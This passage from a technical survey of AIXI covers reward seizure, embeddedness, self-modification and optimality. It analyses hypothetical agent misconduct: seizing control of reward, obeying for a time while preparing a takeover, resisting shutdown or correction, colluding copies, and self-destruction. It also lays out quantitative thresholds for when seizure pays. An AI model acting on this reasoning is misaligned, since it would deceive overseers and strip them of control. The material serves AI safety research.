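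If obedience gives the agent a reward of 0.99 per step, it receives 990 in total. Seizing control of the reward could at best equal this, and only if success were certain, so an attempt is never worthwhile.

Now add a risk of 0.1% after each step that the reward will permanently stop, perhaps because the supervisors end the project. The expected number of rewarded steps under obedience falls from 1,000 to

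(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)/0.001 ≈ 632

At a reward of 0.99 per step, obedience is now worth about 626. If seizure removes the risk from the moment the attempt begins, the attempt is still worth 990p, and the threshold for p falls to about 63%. The table gives the thresholds for both reward levels.

| Reward for obedience | No risk that reward stops | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per step | 81% | 51% |
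| 0.99 per step | Never worthwhile | 63% |

Giving the agent high rewards protects the supervisors well if the agent expects them to continue, but much less if it expects interruptions. The danger in this example comes mostly from the 0.1% risk at each step, which adds up over a long horizon.

When there is no such risk, lengthening the horizon has a limited effect, because the agent always needs a better chance of success than the fraction of the maximum reward that it already receives. If it receives 0.8 per step, seizure is never worthwhile with fewer than 50 steps left. Beyond that, the chance of success it needs falls towards 80% as the lifetime grows. If it receives 0.99 per step, the chance it needs falls towards 99%.

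The agent may also be able to wait. Suppose obedience gives a reward of 0.8 per step, there is no risk of interruption, and an immediate attempt has a 70% chance of success. The attempt has an expected reward of 693, so obeying forever is better. But if the agent could raise its chance to 95% by obeying for 100 steps while it prepares, it would receive 80 during those steps and expect 0.95 × 890, or 845.5, afterwards. The total of 925.5 is better than either alternative, and the supervisors would see only obedience during the 100 steps.

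### Objections and later work

On the podcast Hear This Idea, the interviewers asked Cohen why the agent would not simply alter its own memory so that the reward always reads 1, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because if people noticed, they would shut the agent down and it would lose all its later rewards. Even after altering its memory, it would still have to prevent anyone from undoing the change. His argument is convincing for an agent that has a long horizon and understands what a shutdown would do to it.

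They also suggested teaching the agent that rewards from a covered camera do not count, by having supervisors put paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. But he accepted that enough such measures might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would give it little weight, which would make the third assumption fail, and he wanted researchers to investigate this.

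Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in an online essay, arguing that a trained system does not try to maximise reward. Training uses reward to select among systems, and the resulting system may never think about reward. One of the interviewers compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which can produce puppies that are good at the task but don't know there was a competition.

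Cohen agreed that a system trained for a narrow task might work like this. But he thought a system that must cope with unfamiliar tasks has to learn from its observations what counts as success, as a player does in a new video game. The system can then interfere with those observations, whatever we call them. He also doubted that anything could get far more reward than a person without trying to. Turner's objection concerns systems that come out of training, so it does not apply to AIXI, whose equation explicitly maximises the sum of its rewards.

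The interviewers raised human evolution as a possible counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet few people consciously try to do so, and many use contraception. Cohen thought evolution selects behaviour slowly and inefficiently. It has had little time to respond to sperm banks, for example, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have never occurred. This explains why the comparison might fail, but it is a forecast about future algorithms.

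Another proposal was to use several advanced agents to keep each other in check. Cohen expected the most capable one to offer the others maximum reward forever if they did not interfere, and saw no reason they would refuse. Two equally capable agents could share defences, such as a system for deflecting comets. Designers could instead give one agent the goal of thwarting the other, but he thought this would last only until one gained an advantage. When an interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, Cohen agreed that doing so is very hard.

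He said the argument generally moves uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. Someone who rejects the conclusion can at least say which assumption they expect to fail.

Later researchers have distinguished between changing the inputs to a reward function, as with the delusion box, and changing the function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses both using causal diagrams. In one of its designs, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly on its latest observation, so a picture taped over the camera would bring no reward unless it also changed those beliefs. A single safeguard may not be enough, since protecting the inputs does not protect the function that evaluates them.

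A forum post, *Reward Function Design*, describes an ambiguity like the one between the box and the camera. Supervisors can punish an AI for lying and stealing only when they catch it, so the AI receives the same rewards whether the rule is "do not lie" or "do not get caught lying". The post argues that the AI will end up following the second rule. The post is mainly about AI that resembles the human brain, but AIXI would have the same difficulty, because a lie that nobody detects never reduces its reward.

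Short horizons are the remedy that follows most directly from the fourth assumption, since an agent that counts only the next few rewards has little to gain from experiments or conquest. Cohen warned on the podcast Hear This Idea that the designers must still be able to end the reward period on time. If an agent maximises reward until a clock signals the end of an hour, it may try to break the clock. The risk then depends on how quickly it could do that, which may be much sooner than it could take over the world.

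*MONA* (2025) tests a short-horizon method in another small grid, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can first block the camera with a box, however. With two boxes, it earns 1 if it pushes one in with the camera unblocked, and 2 if it blocks the camera and pushes in both. The designers' own scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for each extra box, so the first outcome scores 1 and the second scores 0.

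Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 and an episode has at most 50 steps, so the total penalty never exceeds 0.5. A second box is therefore always worth the extra steps to an agent that plans over the whole episode. But blocking the camera brings no reward by itself, so an agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to do it.

Such an agent would also have no reason to prepare for anything useful. The method therefore adds a second signal, the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead. *MONA* concludes that this combination can reduce multi-step reward seizure. In the grid, however, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly in the intended way. An overseer of a more capable agent would have to recognise the first steps of a plan without already knowing the solution.

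## Whether AIXI can understand its own death and damage, from 2003 on

The argument that AIXI would defend itself assumes that it knows someone can switch it off. Hutter's definition puts this in doubt, because AIXI computes outside the environment. The programs in its equation can describe a supervisor pulling out a plug, or an anvil falling on a computer, but they cannot change the max operators, which stand for AIXI's future choices. The equation therefore assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best available action in every cycle up to the horizon, whatever happens to any machine in the environment.

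Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Critics call such an agent Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter. Any real machine is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it acts on, and things in that world can read, damage or change it.

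### A game against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky promised the AGI mailing list a challenge that a human could pass and AIXItl could not. It had to be fair and physically possible, and success would be measured only by reward, so it would not depend on anyone's views about friendly AI. Shane Legg guessed that AIXItl would have to judge statements like Gödel's, which are true but which a consistent formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would learn the judge's method from its rewards, and he expected it to far outperform humans at this task.

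His challenge was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against an exact copy. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But a player who knows that the opponent is an exact copy in the same situation can reason that both will choose alike. Each will then get either 3 or 1, so it is better to cooperate.

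AIXI cannot reason this way about its copy, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. AIXItl is computable, but none of the programs it runs has enough time to simulate a second AIXItl. A program might still reason about the copy without simulating it, but it would have to prove any claim it based on that reasoning.

Yudkowsky drew from such cases the general rule that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, and not just its own body. He credited Wei Dai with a simpler version, which compares the state of everything given each choice. AIXI cannot follow either rule, because the weight of each program in its equation stays the same whichever action AIXI is considering.

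It is less clear that AIXI would do badly if the game were repeated. Two copies that start with the same history always make the same move and receive the same percept, so their histories never diverge. The short hypothesis that the other player's move always matches one's own therefore fits every round. It is wrong about the mechanism, since it treats the agent's action as the cause, but it predicts correctly. Suppose an AIXI that has only ever defected gives this hypothesis a probability of x, and otherwise expects its opponent to defect forever. With m rounds left, it gains by cooperating once to find out if

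x > 1/(2m + 1)

This limit is one third for a single round and about 0.5% for 100 rounds. The shortcut works only while the copies' histories are identical. If they had different tasks or saw the game through different cameras, each would need to work out what AIXI would do with a different history, and none of its hypotheses can predict this.

### The anvil

The debate resumed in 2014 on LessWrong, mainly between defenders of AIXI and two critics, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Their best-known example is a robot controlled by AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen.

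Bensinger set out the case in *The Problem with AIXI* (posted under the name Rob B), a dialogue in which a fictional defender called Xia suggests repairs. Bensinger argues that AIXI would have expectations about what comes after the anvil, but that they would be wrong. If it had spent its life in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that grit on its camera lens blurred the picture, it might expect a smashed camera to give a clearer picture.

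Xia suggests a scanner that reads the state of the computer's transistors, so that AIXI receives percepts about its own hardware. Rob B replies that AIXI could predict every reading and still misunderstand what damage does. It would keep assuming that its future actions will come from a correct calculation on an intact memory, because this assumption is built into the equation.

One defender argued that the evidence would nevertheless lead AIXI to a program that simulates a robot much like itself. But the defender encountered the barrier when trying to trace the physics through such a simulation. The program can model a signal travelling from the camera into the processor, but it has to take the robot's next movement from AIXI's chosen action, even if an anvil has just flattened the simulated processor. A critic conceded in turn that AIXI does consider programs in which the world responds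 to its actions for now and will later respond to a simulated approximation of AIXI instead, but saw no reason why AIXI would find these programs likely.

Hutter has reportedly always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argued that people have long believed in a soul separate from the body and have mostly got along fine. The comparison leaves out pain, which makes people protect their bodies whatever they believe about the soul; people who cannot feel pain do injure themselves badly.

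### Teaching caution by reward

For AIXI, a lower reward can serve as pain. Xia proposes that a supervisor reduce the reward whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil and increase it for each step away from a volcano. AIXI would not need to understand death. It generalises extremely well, so after eight dangers that came with a warning, it should predict the ninth.

Bensinger mainly objects that AIXI would learn to predict the supervisor rather than the danger. If it expected the supervisor to overlook an unfamiliar hazard, it would expect no penalty and have no reason to stay away. It might also notice that penalties come only when a hand is near the button, and test this by walking to the edge of a cliff unsupervised. Penalties for approaching cliffs would be harmless to a robot that researches cancer, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work near the edge, where one wrong movement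 is fatal.

The penalties would also have to be enormous. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.8 per step, and suspects that a source of reward at the bottom of a cliff would give it 1 per step. It expects to lose five steps' reward from the fall and nothing more. Jumping raises its expected reward if it considers the suspicion more than about 2% likely to be true. If AIXI knew that it would receive nothing after a fruitless jump, the probability would have to be above 80%. To make it equally cautious without that knowledge, supervisors would have to convince it that a fruitless jump brings a penalty of about 796, almost everything it can expect to earn. Bensinger accepts that a penalty of this size might keep AIXI from jumping, but warns that fear of the penalty might dominate everything else AIXI does.

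Xia also suggests letting the agent experience minor damage under supervision, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows the robot's right arm. A later proposal developed this idea by changing how AIXI treats its past actions. AIXI normally takes them as given, even if it would not have chosen them. If an electrode in its hardware makes the arm move wrongly, AIXI carries on from there and learns nothing about the electrode. The modified agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. Its camera shows what the arm did, so it can learn to predict any mismatch as part of the environment.

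After enough harmless interference, the shortest explanation might describe how the hardware moves the arm. It would then predict that crushing the hardware ruins every later action. The proposal includes a proof that the modified agent earns as much reward under computable interference as an undisturbed AIXI would in a world that sometimes changes its actions. However, the argument that minor interference would teach the agent about the anvil is informal, and it requires engineers to tamper with the robot before it can destroy itself.

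### A robot that has to change its program

Soares's examples concerned changes to the agent's program, which can matter even when nothing threatens its survival. In one game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega leaves its cargo for Rob only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that commits Rob to dropping its own cargo. Rob must install this program, let it run, and then resume control. A very small program written for the game wins the $100, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls Rob's output and not the registers that hold its own code.

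In another game, the opponent defects if Rob's processor heats up. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and cannot stop calculating to keep the processor cool.

A defender suggested a way to win the first game. AIXItl's action could be a complete program for Rob to run, with a backup of AIXItl stored elsewhere in memory and reloaded afterwards. AIXItl would then choose the commitment as it chooses any other action. Soares had warned that an AIXItl with its output connected to its own source code would no longer be AIXItl, and that little could be proved about it. The backup avoids this problem. But the defender admitted that this AIXItl would still not understand that it might die, and would have no control over the backup.

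### Programs that stop

Xia's last suggestion for the anvil problem is to include programs that halt, so that halting can represent the end of the agent's experience. The universal prior already contains something similar, since some programs print the history so far and then nothing more. AIXI can therefore represent an end to its percepts, but the difficulty is how much weight it gives that possibility.

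A shorter version of *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI would give tiny weight to any program that prints its history and then stops when the anvil lands, because a simpler program prints the same history and carries on. If the rule about stopping takes 20 extra bits, the program that stops has about a millionth of the simpler one's weight. Xia objects that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a universal predictor should expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees, but says that the hours before an accident do not usually look like a countdown. He compares AIXI to a person who has repeatedly burned and cut himself while making toast. That person has good reason to expect another injury, but hardly any to expect that the next attempt will end the universe.

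The argument is about which hypothesis is simplest given AIXI's own percepts. A person who has seen others die can conclude that he will die too. AIXI can also learn that anvils destroy people and computers, but nothing in its hypotheses identifies one of those computers as its own.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) based a formal account of death on the programs that stop. A policy needs a percept to produce its next action, so if the environment sends none, the interaction ends. They interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure as the probability that the agent dies at that step, although one can also read it as ignorance. On their interpretation, if the two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.37, the agent has a 3% chance of dying.

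They proved that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program this value. (The proof uses a version of the equation that counts rewards received before death. In the equation given earlier, a program that stops before cycle m drops out of the sum altogether.)

Because death is always worth 0, the agent's attitude to it depends on the scale of its rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't affect the agent's choices, since every policy loses the same amount. But a dead agent has no rewards to subtract from. If an agent has ten steps left at a reward of 0.3 per step, living is worth 3 and death is worth 0. After the subtraction, living is worth −7 and death is still worth 0.

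Martin and colleagues proved two theorems about when AIμ, which knows its environment from the start, would choose to die. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately when another action would bring it some reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, it takes such a fatal action as soon as one is available, unless it could live on without receiving any negative reward.

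They tentatively suggested building agents with negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is also dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself. If blowing up the building were the quickest way to end its percepts, the agent would have no reason to choose a method that spared the people inside.

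AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but surviving makes it underestimate the danger. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of death, and AIXI initially gives equal weight to this risky hypothesis and to one that predicts the same percepts without any risk. Each step it survives multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 0.99. After 100 steps, AIXI gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 27%, and after 1,000 steps, about 1 in 23,000. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of the risk along the path it actually takes approaches zero, whatever the true risk is.

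AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If staying on a path is perfectly safe and stepping off the cliff beside it is fatal, an AIXI that starts out wary of the cliff stays on the path. It then collects no evidence about whether stepping off would kill it, so it remains wary. An AIXI that takes real risks and survives them becomes increasingly confident that it cannot die.

These results do not settle whether the robot drops the anvil. AIμ avoids doing so because it already knows the anvil is fatal. AIXI must get this prediction from its prior, where Bensinger's argument about program length applies. Surviving other dangers would lead AIXI to consider the prediction even less likely.

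### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent's actions can change the agent by damaging it or by deliberately rewriting it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied deliberate rewriting in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always gives the highest score.

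Whether the agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it scores 1 for each win and expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, but would win only 5 if it no longer had a reason to play well.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the rewrite | Score without rewrite | Score with rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Uses the new goal to score the future | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Uses the present goal and assumes it will play as before | 60 | 60 |
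| Realistic | Uses the present goal and foresees that its play will get worse | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues proved that it changes itself only in ways that leave it acting optimally by that original goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may rewrite or damage itself by accident. Agents that treat themselves as separate from the world are typically ignorant in this sense. This fits AIXI, whose equation always assumes that AIXI will make the future choices.

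The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent can foresee what each change would do, an ability AIXI lacks. It also does not rule out the agent manipulating its percepts, as with the delusion box. Giving an agent a better understanding of itself can also make it harder to control, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they chose the wrong goal.

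### Reflective oracles

AIXI fails to recognise copies of itself partly because it is incomputable. Its forecasts are guaranteed to improve only if its hypotheses include the true environment, and they do not include environments that contain another AIXI.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing agent to the list does not solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Each works out its own best policy, which may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's forecasts and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who use that class.

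Researchers at MIRI constructed such a class using a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. This one answers questions about programs that can consult it, such as whether a program prints 1 with a probability greater than one half. A paradox could arise if a program queried the oracle about itself and then did the opposite of the answer, but the oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so neither answer is false.

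A version of AIXI that considers every program with access to the oracle needs only the same oracle to compute its own actions, so its hypotheses include agents like itself. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that an ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle, giving answers that eventually converge. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because it gives reflective AIXI a procedure that improves the longer it runs. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself.

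A reflective oracle does not by itself solve the anvil problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe the 2016 result as a solution for agents that still treat themselves as separate from their environment. Such an agent could predict what another AIXI would do, and might watch an anvil destroy that AIXI, without concluding that an anvil could destroy its own computer.

### Putting the agent's actions inside the model

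Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so one set of rules has to explain both what the agent does and what it perceives. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

The negative result concerns a simple environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's predictor learns this easily. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the last action. But no program can generate these sequences, and the proof lets an adversary choose them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly.

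They also proved that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff wanted, makes the forecasts reliable in every deterministic environment they consider, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, and think it unlikely.

Rescaling removes the predictor's error, so the two theorems together imply that the probability missing from the correct percept was assigned to the possibility that no percept comes at all. If missing probability means death, an adversary could make joint AIXI repeatedly overestimate its risk of death in a perfectly safe world. Critics usually expect AIXI to make the opposite mistake. The paper proves nothing about anvils, self-damage or resistance to being switched off, so the arguments that AIXI would fail in these ways remain plausible but unproven.

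### When the agent meets its copies

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, also drop the separation between agent and world. Each of their agents holds beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability s expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy s is 1, so the agent cooperates. This reasoning is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. It recommends defecting even against a copy, because one player's choice does not cause the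 other's.

The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy and its surroundings always carry some information about each other.

They constructed the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, to let such agents predict one another consistently. It can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. The agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each does almost as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This meets Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge, but with a different agent from AIXI.

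Copies that cooperate with each other need not cooperate with people. A person's choices are usually much less closely linked to the agent's than a copy's are, so the agent has less evidential reason to cooperate with people. The copies could also help each other seize control of their reward.

### Less defensive or more reckless

If AIXI does not foresee its own destruction, its supervisors can unplug it more safely than the argument from self-defence suggests. Bensinger concluded that Cartesian agents are not plausible candidates for either friendly or unfriendly AI, because they could not improve themselves much without first losing this defect. He still expected AIXI, given enough data, to seize its reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it pressing the button.

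The machines AIXI builds need not share its inability to understand its own death and damage. Bensinger thought an AIXI that designed computable AIs to work in its environment would soon learn not to make them Cartesian, since it could watch the Cartesian ones fail. It could then have guards that understood they could be damaged, and these guards might protect its computer as well as its button.

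The same failure to foresee its own death could make AIXI more dangerous. Suppose it runs a chemical plant, has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 0.8 per step. A new process would raise this to 0.9, but has a 20% chance of causing an immediate explosion that would destroy the plant and AIXI's computer. If AIXI foresaw that the explosion would end its rewards, it would value the new process at 720 and keep the old one, which is worth 800. If it expected the explosion to reduce its total reward by only 50, it would value the new process at 890 and adopt it. The plant's workers are safer in the first case, but AIXI gives no weight to their lives in either.

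## How the claims that AIXI is optimal were weakened, from 2010 on

Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal relative to its own prior. He also conjectured that it is asymptotically optimal, a standard defined without reference to the prior. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the most any policy could get from the same position. The agent lives forever and discounts later rewards, which keeps their total finite.

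*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the agent and the best policy to shrink to zero. The weak version requires only the average gap over the agent's life to shrink to zero, so the agent may make serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is, including AIXI. He extended the analysis in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

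### Why AIXI stops exploring

Orseau's key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. We can then describe a second environment that is identical up to AIXI's last experiment but afterwards gives more reward for an action AIXI no longer tries. AIXI sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way and never gets the higher reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with two actions, which we can think of as buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The doubtful button gives 0 until some unknown step, if ever, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the doubtful button always giving 0, 1/4 to its giving 1 from the start, and 1/4 to all later starting times combined. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%.

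Always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5 per step. Trying the doubtful one immediately costs a tenth of the discounted total if it fails, which leaves 0.45. The try is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so the agent experiments. Now suppose it tries the doubtful button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will never pay has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth at most

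102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent presses the safe button. It learns nothing about the doubtful button by doing this, so the calculation stays the same and it never tries the doubtful button again. If that button starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will get half the available reward forever. A single failure at any step after the first few is enough to make the agent stop trying the doubtful button.

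The agent is acting correctly by its own probabilities. It gives up a small chance of a large gain because the expected loss from experimenting is too large, as a person might stop buying lottery tickets.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, AIXI's or any other, is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. In an environment where one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing the worse action many times in a row. But another environment gives the same rewards until a long enough unbroken run of the worse action unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never completes that run, so it never discovers the higher reward.

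An agent like AIXI can achieve weak optimality under the usual kind of discounting if it also has bursts of exploration. But no deterministic program can achieve it, because every such program has a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses. Under some discounts that make the agent more far-sighted as it ages, no deterministic policy achieves even weak optimality.

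### The dogmatic prior

An agent that explores too little keeps the bias its prior gave it. The severity of that bias depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. For Solomonoff's predictor the choice matters little, because changing the machine changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

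The argument starts with any policy that a program can compute, such as always doing nothing. As long as the agent follows this policy, the environment sends the percepts one would ordinarily expect. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever. We can call this environment the threat.

The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to the threat and the rest to an ordinary universal prior. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is also a universal prior, and some universal machine produces it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a version with weights of 1 − ε and ε, for any small ε. The table shows AIXI's choice when ε is 0.01 and doing nothing earns 0.2 per step.

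| Next action | Reward per step under the threat (99%) | Reward per step under the ordinary prior (1%) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, as the policy requires | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.01 |

AIXI does nothing, even if another action would earn a reward of 1 per step. Experience cannot correct this while AIXI obeys, because the threat and the ordinary prior predict the same percepts, so their weights are still 99% and 1% after a million steps. AIXI has a reason to disobey only if its expected reward from obeying falls to 0.01 or less. If it then disobeys and receives any reward, the threat is refuted.

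Leike and Hutter calculate that this machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01. With those extra bits, Solomonoff's predictor could make about seven more errors on a deterministic sequence, but AIXI can lose almost all its reward, because it never sees what the forbidden action would have led to.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a game in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right, AIXI follows it and averages 1/3, while guessing at random would average 1/2. An AIXI that counts only the next reward avoids this problem because it ignores later punishments.

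Another of their constructions is a universal machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions for a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing the chosen action to the rest of the program. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so neither action makes any percept more likely. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

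AIXItl has a further weakness, because it runs only programs it can prove never overstate their expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a machine that runs programs but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would claim an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot prove that any program on this machine meets its condition, and has none to run.

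Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, and their theorems do not show that AIXI would behave badly on a typical machine. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require it to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

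### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. In the earlier example with environments A and B, always going right was not Pareto optimal, because trying right once and then adapting was better. If we add an environment C, the adapting policy no longer rules it out. In C, going right first gives a reward of 0, as in A. Going right again then gives 1 on every remaining step, while going left gives 0 forever. Over 100 cycles in C, always going right earns 99 and the adapting policy earns 0.

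The general proof does the same for any two policies. It takes a history after which they choose differently and constructs an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Because the class contains all such environments, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including AIXI and a policy of doing nothing.

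The Legg-Hutter score and balanced Pareto optimality depend on which universal Turing machine defines the prior. Suppose AIXI uses one machine and the score uses another, whose prior gives 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score. AIXI gets the highest score only when it uses the same prior as the score.

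Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. Hutter's theorem that AIXI learns to predict its own history still holds, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can predict the results of the actions that prior leads it to take.

### Thompson sampling

One repair is to make the agent occasionally act on hypotheses it considers unlikely. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted a method that the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. The agent draws one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were the true one. It continues long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, then draws again using its updated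 probabilities.

Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses about what happens if it acts. It gives 99% probability to earning 0 forever and 1% to earning 1 per step forever. Doing nothing still earns 0.2 per step. AIXI never acts, but Thompson sampling has a 1% chance at each draw of picking the optimistic hypothesis and acting on it. After 300 draws, the chance that it has acted at least once is about 95%. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 per step from its first action on.

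Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment in its class, a guarantee called asymptotic optimality in mean. It gives no rate, so the agent may take arbitrarily long to do well. It is also weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, because the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as their probability shrinks. Their paper includes an example where the agent does this.

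Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999 every time, and among 100 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. An agent that acts for only 100 steps does best by staying with the first machine, where it earns just 0.1 less than if it had known the best machine from the start. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

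The guarantee compares the agent's performance with the best still possible from its present position. If the pessimistic hypothesis in the example is true, the agent moves, gets 0 forever, and still counts as optimal because no policy could now do better. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that the agent must explore them in case they contain something valuable. To bound the total reward lost since the start, they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

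*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced an agent called Inq, which achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. This is consistent with the 2011 result, which covers only deterministic policies.

### The price of exploring everything

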